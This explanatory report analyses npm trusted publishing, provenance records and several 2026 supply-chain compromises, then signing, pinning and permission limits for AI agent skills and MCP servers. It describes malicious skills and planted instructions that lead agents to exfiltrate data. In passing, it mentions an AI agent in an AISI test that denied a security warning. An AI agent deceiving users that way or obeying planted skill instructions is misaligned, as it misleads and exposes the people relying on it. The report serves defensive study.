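A provenance record doesn't prevent a thief with a stolen token from publishing a release that has no record. Trusted publishing tries to remove the need for a stored token. The maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, npm checks the job's identity token and accepts the release. If the package and its source are both public, npm adds a provenance record automatically.

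npm's documentation, last edited in September 2025, describes these temporary credentials as ones that "cannot be extracted or reused". Attackers extracted one eight months later.

GitHub has restricted npm's older ways of publishing. In December 2025 it revoked npm's original long-lived tokens and limited new publishing tokens to 90 days (GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025)). Some tokens can skip the second login factor so that automated jobs can use them. Since the end of July 2026, these tokens have been unable to change a package's maintainers or its trusted publishing settings (GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026)). The Hacker News (2026) reports that they will later be unable to publish directly.

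The most important new option is staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026. npm holds a staged release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. As of September, a trusted publishing configuration can only stage releases unless the maintainer also allows it to publish directly, and nobody can approve a release until npm finishes scanning it for malware.

PyPI also offers trusted publishing under the same OpenSSF standard and, like npm, still accepts ordinary tokens. Reliable figures on adoption are scarce. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes trusted and staged publishing on npm as optional and unevenly adopted. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) states that trusted publishing covers "a large majority of npm publishers", meaning those whose build service npm supports,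 whether or not they have turned it on.

Trusted publishing also depends on identifying the right repository, and names are an unreliable way to do that. If one owner gives up a name and another takes it, the new owner's builds could get tokens that look like the old owner's. To prevent this, GitHub (2026) now puts permanent ID numbers in the tokens of repositories created after 18 June 2026, but owners of most older repositories have to opt in. In October, Adebayo (2026) reported a weakness involving slugs, the short names that identify a project in a web address, in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*. The figure of 1,500 counts packages that were at risk, whether or not anyone attacked them.

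### Level 2, Level 3 and the TanStack attack

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for trustworthy builds. At Build Level 1, a provenance record must exist. At Level 2, a hosted build service must produce and sign it. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build cannot influence another and code running inside a build cannot reach the credentials used to sign its record. npm's provenance meets Level 2.

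An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, showed why isolation matters. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, and the malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some belonging to the AI company Mistral. SLSA (2026) explains that an outsider's pull request ran code in one of the project's automated jobs. That code tampered with stored files that the release job later reused. There, the attackers' code took the job's identity token and published the packages.

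Sigstore then issued genuine certificates because it had received a genuine token. Several news reports said the malicious packages had valid Level 3 records. SLSA's maintainers object that the build service didn't meet Level 3, and that a service that did would have blocked this method of attack. They are right, but a user looking at the green check mark couldn't easily tell which level the build service met. To reach Level 3 on GitHub, a project currently has to use a shared workflow that someone else controls, so the project's users have to trust whoever controls it instead.

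### What a valid record proves

A valid npm record proves only that someone with access to a particular build's identity signed for a file with a particular hash. If nothing hostile was running inside the build, it also proves that the file came from the source and build it names. Most people take a record to mean this second statement, which is usually true but was false for the TanStack packages. Their records gave the correct repository and workflow, but the malware had come from elsewhere.

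A record can be true in both senses even if the source code is malicious or the people who wrote it are dishonest. It also doesn't show that anyone reviewed the code, that the maintainer approved the release, or that the package's dependencies are safe.

### GHAPPIER, September 2026

The GHAPPIER attack produced a record that was true in both senses. The compromised package, @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, is an MCP server. On 9 September 2026, somebody used its maintainer's account for 105 minutes and published a release containing GHAPPIER, a program that gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an investigation by the security company CloudSEK.

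The attacker could already change the project's main branch, its official line of source code. They altered the release workflow so that any change to that branch would start it. Fourteen minutes later, they altered it again so that it could publish without anyone present. Their first malicious version, 0.2.20, made the package impossible to install. The second, 0.2.21, worked and was the newest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds.

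GitHub's build service built the malicious release, npm accepted it through trusted publishing, and the record in Sigstore's log correctly identifies the attacker's change as the source. CloudSEK found no exploited flaw in GitHub, npm or any package. It concluded that provenance shows where an artefact was built but not whether its source can be trusted.

An isolated Level 3 build would have made no difference, because the malicious code was in the source. Checking that the package came from the expected repository and workflow would not have protected users either, because it did come from them. Trusted publishing removed the need for a stored publishing token, but it also let anyone who could change the main branch publish to npm.

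CloudSEK couldn't establish how the attacker got into the account. It suspects a malicious extension or package infected the developer's machine. Similar code in another victim's repository matched PolinRider, a campaign known to steal credentials. Other researchers attribute PolinRider to North Korea, but CloudSEK's check did not confirm this. As with MemTensor, somebody may have deceived the maintainer, but there is no evidence of it.

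CloudSEK traced GHAPPIER to at least 65 public repositories and 22 accounts, and found no evidence that the attackers had compromised any organisation. The malware ran only when someone started the MCP server, so people who installed the package but never used it were unaffected, and blocking installation scripts would not have protected the rest. When CloudSEK published its report on 20 September, the maintainer had issued no warning and the two main public databases had no entry. During those 11 days, a user checking version 0.2.21 would have found a valid provenance record and no official warning.

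### @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, August 2026

The GHAPPIER attacker had taken over a maintainer's account. Twelve days earlier, an outsider without such access had published malicious releases of another package after opening a pull request that no maintainer approved.

The npm package @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen generates some of the code that web applications need to exchange data with a server. On 28 August a GitHub user, p00paboot, opened a pull request that claimed to add tests, and posted a comment on it. The project's release workflow treated a comment with certain wording as permission to publish, without checking who had written it. Kennedy (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud worm hits openapi-react-query-codegen*, explains that the workflow then ran the pull request's code in a job with publishing rights.

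Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions, all with valid provenance. Kennedy's analysis lists two of them as malicious in one place and clean in another, but it also reports that valid provenance records accompanied the attack.

The malware stole credentials and used them to infect more packages on npm, RubyGems (the Ruby registry) and, for the first time in this family of malware, PyPI. It could also steal a build job's identity token and use it to get real Sigstore certificates for the packages it infected. More malicious releases could then have valid provenance records, even if the packages' maintainers had configured their workflows sensibly.

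At 20:18 UTC, about 20 minutes after the pull request, a user publicly reported the malicious versions. The p00paboot account replied 11 minutes later, "Seems fine to me. Stop spreading misinformation." The AI agent in AISI's test had answered Sinan Can Demir's warning with a similar denial. Provenance could make such a denial more persuasive, because anyone who checked the release would have found a valid provenance record.

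Unsafe settings of this kind, which Valsorda's survey had already found behind several compromises, fall outside what SLSA evaluates, according to its maintainers.

### Red Hat and AsyncAPI

Two attacks earlier in the summer were more like GHAPPIER, because the attackers put their code into the source before the build. On 1 June an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious changes to several repositories without code review. Unit 42 counted at least 32 affected packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week. In July, attackers got an automated account's token at AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages, and used it to change code that the project's workflows published automatically. Microsoft (2026) describes the result as valid provenance for packages built from unauthorised changes.

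SLSA has a separate set of requirements, the Source Track, that covers this earlier stage. It calls for a record of how each change entered the source, including who was involved and whether the project's review rules were met. A user could then refuse a package whose source had skipped review. This could have stopped the Red Hat releases if the attacker couldn't also get a second account to approve the changes. It is much less useful for the many popular packages with only one maintainer.

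### Testing provenance against event-stream, xz and Axios

npm had no provenance records in 2018, and xz Utils did not reach users through npm, so for two of these attacks the test has to be hypothetical. The results depend on what users do with the records. Someone who ignores them would have been no safer in any of the three cases.

| Malicious release | What provenance could have done | Policy needed |
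|---|---|---|
| event-stream 3.3.6 | Made no difference | None would have worked |
| flatmap-stream, the version with harmful code | Blocked the uploaded file and exposed the mismatch with its source | Require a record for every package, including indirect dependencies |
| xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | Blocked the altered archive or exposed the mismatch | Accept only archives built from the repository by a hosted service, or rebuild and compare them |
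| Axios 1.14.1 | Blocked the release | Refuse a release without a record if earlier ones had one |
| Axios 0.30.4 | Blocked the release | Require a record for every package |

A provenance record for event-stream itself would have been accurate, because an authorised maintainer published version 3.3.6 and its source listed flatmap-stream as a dependency.

The harmful code in flatmap-stream was in the file on npm but not in the public source. A user who required provenance records for indirect dependencies would have forced the attacker to put the code in the source too, which the attacker could easily have done as the project's owner. The package would then have been easier to investigate, but few people had any reason to read the source of an obscure dependency. The requirement would also reject every honest package without a record.

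Provenance would have been more useful against the Axios attackers. An installer that rejected any release without a provenance record when earlier releases had one would have blocked 1.14.1. It would probably have accepted 0.30.4, because earlier releases in that older series may not have had records either.

However, a rule that blocked the actual releases might not have stopped the attack. The attackers could have used Jason Saayman's GitHub account to try to get a valid record from the project's own workflow, as the GHAPPIER attacker later did. The GHAPPIER attacker changed the workflow twice and had one failed release, and somebody might have noticed similar activity in a project as closely watched as Axios.

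### Reproducible builds and xz

A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Independent rebuilders can then detect tampering without trusting the original build service. SLSA's maintainers recommend using rebuilders alongside provenance because rebuilders don't share the original project's build environment. For example, a clean rebuild of the TanStack packages would not have matched the malicious ones.

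For xz, the result of a reproducible-build check depends on which files people compare. Linux distributions have mostly used reproducible builds to check that their finished packages match the source archive they started from. That check would have passed, because everyone would have started with Jia Tan's altered archive and produced the same backdoored library.

Comparing the archive with the public repository could have exposed the attack. A hosted build or an independent rebuild from the repository would have left out the part that activated the backdoor.

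This comparison is difficult because different versions of the standard tools produce slightly different generated files for the archive. Anyone rebuilding the archive would have needed the same tool versions to avoid false alarms. Building directly from the repository, as Arch now does, avoids the archive.

As a maintainer, Jia Tan could still have committed the missing part of the backdoor to the repository, and a hosted build would have included it and given it an accurate provenance record. But Lasse Collin would then have had a chance to see it. With provenance, Jia Tan would have run a greater risk of discovery, which is of some use against an attacker who had already worked toward this for two years.

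### What defenders say in reply

GitHub (2026) argues that supply-chain attacks combine several weaknesses, so no single measure, including provenance, can stop them, and the aim should be to break the most important links. It considers removing long-lived credentials from build services the most useful thing a project can do.

That is a reasonable defence of trusted publishing. An attacker with an ordinary publishing token can use it from anywhere without touching the project's source. If a project allows only trusted publishing, the attacker has to get into the repository or the build and usually leaves traces there.

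Provenance also works quite well against impostors, because someone who copies a project can't get a record from the original repository. A user who required a record from Postmark's repository would have rejected phanpak's postmark-mcp. But the user would have had to know which repository to expect, and the people who installed the copy evidently hadn't checked.

There is good evidence that provenance speeds up investigations. The npm records for Axios showed at once that 1.14.1 had not come through the build service that released 1.14.0, and the log entry for GHAPPIER led straight to the attacker's change. The @7nohe attacker later removed the malicious changes from the visible pull requests, but could not remove the records from the log.

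It is less clear that provenance speeds up discovery. Users noticed without provenance that Axios had been compromised, within about an hour. Discovery could be faster if projects monitored their own releases. Both TanStack jobs that published malware ended in failure, and SLSA's maintainers think an alert for jobs that publish but fail would have caught the attack within minutes. CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever somebody changes what starts a release workflow. For GHAPPIER, this would have warned the maintainer 14 minutes before the workflow could publish unattended.

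Several of GitHub's other changes address weaknesses that provenance does not. In June 2026 it stopped less trusted jobs from changing stored files that release jobs use, which blocked the method used to attack TanStack. It also changed a default to make it harder for workflows to run an outsider's code. But the AsyncAPI attack in July and the @7nohe attack in August both began with an outsider's code, so the new default did not protect every project.

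Staged publishing would probably have done more against GHAPPIER than any improvement to the provenance record. The attacker could change the source and the workflow, but would also have needed the maintainer's second login factor to approve the release. The same requirement would have made a stolen browser session less useful to the Axios attackers. Staged publishing does not protect against a dishonest maintainer, who can approve their own release.

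Delaying updates helps users even if the maintainer's defences fail. Since July, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. The malicious dforge-mcp version was the newest for less than 36 minutes. A delay works only if somebody else finds the problem in time, and three days would not have been enough for the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for five weeks.

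InfoQ describes a debate over whether authors should also sign their releases. If the authors had kept their signing keys off the build service and users had required their signatures, the attackers who got into TanStack's and @7nohe's release jobs could not have produced an acceptable release. The GHAPPIER attacker might still have produced one if the maintainer's computer was infected and the key was on it. Author signing did not stop Jia Tan, who signed the backdoored xz archives with a key that distributions had good reason to accept.

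## Signing, pinning and permission limits for agent skills

Unlike an npm package, a skill usually has no build step for a provenance record to describe, because users install the same folder that is in the author's repository. Users need to know who approved that folder and whether anyone has changed it since. A signature, which is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved an exact set of files, can show both, but few skills have one so far.

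### What publishers have to prove

The clearest identity rules are for MCP servers. The official MCP Registry, which is still a preview, ties each server's name to a GitHub account or an internet domain. Someone who logs in to GitHub as alice can only publish servers whose names start with "io.github.alice". To use a company's domain, a publisher must add a DNS record or put a file on the company's website. Only owners of a GitHub organisation can publish under its name, although ordinary members once could too.

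The MCP Registry holds descriptions of servers, while the programs are on npm, PyPI and similar sites. According to the registry's *Package Types*, package owners have to put the server's name inside the package, and the registry looks for it there to stop people from listing packages that aren't theirs. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-45781* describes a serious flaw, since fixed, in this check for container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run). When the site that hosted an image was limiting the registry's requests, the registry skipped the check and accepted the listing. The registry doesn't verify that the publisher of a remote server controls its address.

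These rules would have prevented phanpak from listing postmark-mcp under Postmark's domain. He could still have listed it under his own GitHub name, because he owned the npm package. The rules help only users who read the whole name and know which owner to expect. The MCP Registry leaves security scanning to package registries and marketplaces and tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

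ClawHub is stricter about plugins than about skills. A plugin's name begins with its owner's name, and ClawHub rejects the plugin if the publisher doesn't control that owner account. OpenClaw also offers trusted publishing for plugins, but only after a first release made the ordinary way. Its ready-made workflow for publishing skills still uses a stored token, the kind of credential that attackers stole from Cline and MemTensor.

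### Fixed versions and signed folders

Pinning means accepting only one exact version, identified by its hash. Every commit (a saved state of a repository) on GitHub already has a hash, so a marketplace can pin a skill without building anything new. Anthropic screens the plugins in its community marketplace automatically and pins each to a commit. Tessl, a skill registry, pins the skills it installs from GitHub so that users get the version Snyk scanned.

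GitHub's tool for installing skills makes pinning optional. GitHub (2026) released it as a preview in April and warns that it doesn't verify the skills. The tool encourages skill authors to make their releases immutable, and GitHub says that users who pin to such a release are "fully protected" if someone takes over the repository. Pinning does protect users while they stay on that release, but not when they move to the next one.

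Marketplaces rely more on scanning than on signatures. skills.sh shows audits from three companies before installation and leaves skills flagged as malicious out of its search results, according to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*. OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* describes a check that rejects any community skill ClawHub has blocked. Skills from official publishers bypass this check, and users can also install a skill directly from a Git repository.

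NVIDIA signs only the skills it publishes itself. It scans and reviews each skill, then signs the whole folder. The signature proves that the released skill is the one NVIDIA signed, but NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* states, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

### One skill through the whole scheme

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, describe a hypothetical skill that uploads reports. Its instructions tell the agent to run a script, which reads a report on the user's computer, retrieves an access token and sends the report to an outside service. With every precaution in place, it would go through these steps:

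1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the folder, including the instructions. Changing a single letter changes the hash.
2. The publisher signs the list of hashes and adds the signature to the folder as a separate file.
3. The user's computer recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher. A strict check also fails if anyone has added a file.
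4. The user pins this version.
5. When a new version appears, the user waits for a set time and reads the changes before accepting it.
6. The program that hosts the agent lets it read one folder of reports and connect only to the upload service. The token allows uploads and nothing else.

The third step depends on where the user gets the certificate that identifies the publisher. NVIDIA offers its certificate for download from a GitHub repository, so anyone who took over that repository could give new users a false one. Users who had saved the real certificate earlier would notice the difference.

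Pinning the folder doesn't pin the other software that the skill installs. In their study of real skills, Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 (99 per cent) of the 2,871 that declared dependencies had at least one without a fixed version. The signed script could therefore stay the same while the packages it uses change.

*We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how Workloft, a small firm, applied the pinning and waiting steps to all 60 skills, plugins and local MCP packages on its main agent machine. A daily scan takes about six seconds and lists every changed file. Approving a changed extension within 14 days requires a written reason. The system gave the right answer in all ten of the firm's own tests, including one with a single added line of instructions and one with no changes. But the scan only sends an alert and doesn't block changed skills, so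 an agent could keep using one until someone acts.

Some attacks have also lasted longer than fourteen days. The copied Paperclip skills on skills.sh stayed malicious for 22 days. Someone who had installed a clean copy and waited two weeks to accept the update would have received the credential stealer, unless they spotted the new instructions when they read the changes.

The last step is the hardest to apply to a single skill. A skill normally runs in the agent's existing session, with all of that session's access, so the user might have to run the uploader in a separate, restricted session. Li and colleagues add that nobody can tell whether such limits are adequate, because the format doesn't require a skill to list what it needs.

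### Where the scheme fails

| What goes wrong | What fails | What could still help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deceives the publisher into accepting a harmful change | The publisher's review before signing | A delay, if somebody notices in time; run-time limits |
| Someone steals the publisher's account | The publisher check, if the thief can also sign | A signing key kept away from the account; existing pins; a delay; run-time limits |
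| The skill is a copy | The user's choice of publisher, since the copier can sign the copy | Knowing which publisher to expect; run-time limits |
| The skill uses material fetched later | The hashes, which cover only the files in the folder | Moving the material into the folder; run-time limits |

Signature and hash checks cannot detect that an attacker has deceived the publisher, because the signature is genuine and the hashes match. The same would have been true if Lasse Collin had personally signed an archive containing Jia Tan's work.

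A thief who has stolen a publisher's GitHub session can't sign as the publisher if signing needs a key on a separate device. But if the build service signs automatically for anyone who can change the main branch, the thief gets a valid signature, just as the GHAPPIER attacker got a valid provenance record.

Pinning protects users from a malicious copy of a skill only if the version they pin is harmless. It would have protected people who installed the Paperclip copies in the first week, before those copies became harmful, but it would have kept the trojan in place for anyone who installed a TrojanPony skill that already contained it.

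The clearest gap is material that a skill fetches later, and AIR's test skill exploited it. A publisher can often close this gap by including the material in the signed folder, but a skill that reports today's prices or news has to fetch current data.

Run-time limits appear in every row because they don't depend on judging the publisher correctly, but they can only cap the damage. Restricting postmark-mcp to Postmark's servers wouldn't have stopped its hidden copies, because they were part of ordinary emails that the user had allowed it to send.

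### The same instructions, a different model

Pinning keeps a skill's text the same, as it does a program's code, but the agent may act on that text differently if the user switches to a new model, asks for something unusual or loads another skill that changes how the agent reads the pinned one. The hash check still passes in these cases because the signed folder has not changed.

In a study cited by Pandey and colleagues, Nöther and colleagues searched for configurations in which ordinary skills lead to malicious actions. They found at least one for most of the 473 popular skills they studied. This shows that a skill's text alone isn't enough to determine whether the skill is safe. Because the search was deliberate, the result doesn't show how often users would run into such a configuration.

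NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* observes that a skill can pass every security check and still make an agent worse. NVIDIA tests each skill by having agents attempt a set of tasks with and without it and scoring the difference, including on security. The results apply only to the agents and tasks tested, so they may no longer hold if a user changes models, even though the signature remains valid. Naming the tested model in the signed record would at least let the user's software warn about a mismatch. Repeating the tests for every new model would cost more, and no set of tasks covers everything a user might ask for.

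Scanners that use language models have the same weakness. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, the verdict stayed the same in 84 per cent of cases. Most changes involved skills already close to a threshold, though two verdicts went from benign to suspicious or malicious.

### Malice and exposure, measured separately

An honest uploader may also have far more access than it needs, such as permission to read every file on the computer when one folder would do. A planted instruction or an ordinary mistake by the model can then cause harm through that access.

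In an October 2026 study, Pandey and colleagues measured this separately from malice. Between 28 July and 25 August they scanned 6,309 skills, 3,947 from skillsmp.com and 2,362 from ClawHub. A language model read each skill's files and classified the skill as benign, suspicious or malicious based on evidence of malicious intent. It also rated the skill's exposure, meaning how serious the consequences of its access could be, from zero to ten. An agent also ran all but three of the skills in an isolated environment, and in most cases a model from another company assessed what happened.

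| Exposure | Benign verdict | Suspicious | Malicious | Share judged benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 | 74.9% |
| High | 745 | 75 | 52 | 85.4% |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 | 97.8% |
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| All skills | 5,971 | 132 | 206 | 94.6% |

Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 (81 per cent) had a benign verdict, so a marketplace that checked only for malice would let them all through without flagging them. Half of all the skills could apparently run commands on the user's computer. A smaller group of 397 could both reach credentials and send data out, and Pandey and colleagues suggest that reviewers could read a group of that size by hand.

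However, a high exposure score doesn't mean a skill has too much access, because the score doesn't account for what the skill needs. A backup tool, for example, has to read a lot of files. The study's closest measure of excess access is the 776 skills (12 per cent) for which the model classified the agent's authority as going beyond the task. That is a much smaller problem than the headline figures suggest, but it is more than twice the number of skills rated suspicious or malicious.

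The benign verdicts have some independent support. Reviewers read in full 140 skills chosen at random from the 5,971 judged benign and found no missed threats. Statistically, this limits the share of missed threats to about 2.1 per cent, so around 125 of the 5,971 could still be threats.

The other verdicts are less reliable because the reviewers had not finished checking them. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were security-testing or hacking tools openly described as such. The 5.4 per cent of skills judged suspicious or malicious is therefore not a count of confirmed attacks, and neither is the similar 5.2 per cent in Liu and colleagues' first study.

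The results also warrant caution because no outsider has evaluated the scanner, and three of the five authors work at Metano Labs, which makes it. The same model usually looked for both malice and exposure in a single reading, which may help explain why no suspicious or malicious skill had low exposure. The sample also left out the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone uses, so the percentages don't describe either marketplace as a whole.

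### Permission lists that don't restrict anything

In at least one major agent, the skill format's optional list of tools sets which tools the agent can use without asking the user to confirm. The agent can still use all the others, even though the list looks like a limit on permissions.

Few authors fill in the field that lists a skill's tools. Pandey and colleagues could read the opening section of 6,061 skills, and 770 (12.7 per cent) listed any tools. The list matched what the skill could do in 166 of those 770 cases (22 per cent). It left something out in 457 cases and included something unnecessary in 304, and 157 lists did both. Authors on ClawHub used the field almost twice as often as those on skillsmp.com, but 88 per cent of their lists left something out, compared with 31 per cent on skillsmp.com.

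On phones and in web browsers, developers' usual mistake was to request too many permissions, because those systems block whatever an app hasn't requested. A skill can still use tools it doesn't list, and skill authors apparently don't bother to list them all. An incomplete list misleads reviewers, but the agent still asks the user before using an unlisted tool. Listing too many tools is worse for the user because it removes confirmation prompts for tools the skill doesn't need.

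The field also can't express access to passwords or other credentials, which is probably what users most want to know about. Four proposals in the standard's repository would add permissions or related declarations. Pandey and colleagues propose that a marketplace or independent assessor work out what each version can do, then sign the result. They haven't built this system.

They also write that the ecosystem currently checks only whether a skill is hostile. That is not quite true of OpenClaw, whose ClawHub audits also give each skill a risk level. But a risk level only informs the user. To enforce limits, the agent's host program has to block any access the user hasn't granted, whatever the skill's author declared. Claude Code's optional isolation does some of this for files and network connections, though it applies to the agent's work as a whole.

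### Late fixes and extra work

Pinning skills and delaying updates hold back security fixes as well as attacks. GitHub's tool skips pinned skills when it updates the rest, so a forgotten pin can keep a known flaw in use for years. Defenders of delays reply that urgent fixes can be exempt. Dependabot exempts them from its three-day wait, and Workloft allows exceptions with a written reason.

Attackers can ask for the exception too. Jia Tan's second backdoored release fixed real errors, and supporters cited those fixes to press Debian to update quickly. An exception is safer if it requires an advisory from someone other than the publisher.

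Even if everybody waits to install new versions, malicious releases can still be found, because security companies examine new packages and have no reason to wait. They found the malicious postmark-mcp and MemTensor releases this way. Skills get less of this attention, as the 22 days on skills.sh showed, so a delay protects users of skills less than users of npm or PyPI packages.

Small publishers would find the extra work hardest. NVIDIA's release process has eight steps, including a set of test tasks, a benchmark report and a document that covers ownership, licence, risks and the regions where people may use the skill. A company with product teams can manage this, but someone who has written two pages of instructions for formatting references probably won't do it, so a marketplace that required it would lose a lot of harmless skills.

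Marketplaces can do most of the security work for skill authors. ClawHub scans every release itself, and GitHub's publishing tool checks a repository's security settings but doesn't make them compulsory. Software could sign a skill automatically, as npm's build services sign provenance records. Automatic checks still create work when they are wrong. OpenClaw can hide a publisher's listings during a review and restore them if the alarm was false. This is reasonable, but an honest author loses users in the meantime.

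### Anonymity and the verified badge

None of the identity checks described here requires a legal name. The MCP Registry requires publishers to control an account or domain, which they can do under a pseudonym, and OpenClaw tells people not to post identity documents in public disputes over names. Stricter checks would exclude publishers who have good reasons to stay anonymous. They would also have limited benefit, since phanpak apparently used his real name.

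For most skills, it is more useful to know that a release came from the same publisher as earlier ones than to know the publisher's real name, and a pseudonym is enough for that. Requiring real names would still make it easier to hold someone responsible after an attack, and harder for one person to run twelve accounts, as the ClawHavoc attackers may have done. Proof of identity makes more sense for a publisher who claims to represent a company.

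False confidence from verification labels is harder to avoid. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* notes that anyone can call a skill "verified" or "official" unless the marketplace forbids it. Even an accurate label can mislead, because a user could easily take it to mean that the extension is safe. "NVIDIA-Verified" covers scanning, testing and a signature, while verification in the MCP Registry establishes only who controls a name.

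NVIDIA and OpenClaw both warn against that reading in their documentation, but people who look only at the badge won't see the warning. More specific labels, such as "published by the owner of example.com" or "unchanged since you approved it in March", would be better. They are less reassuring than "verified", and a user can tell what they don't cover.
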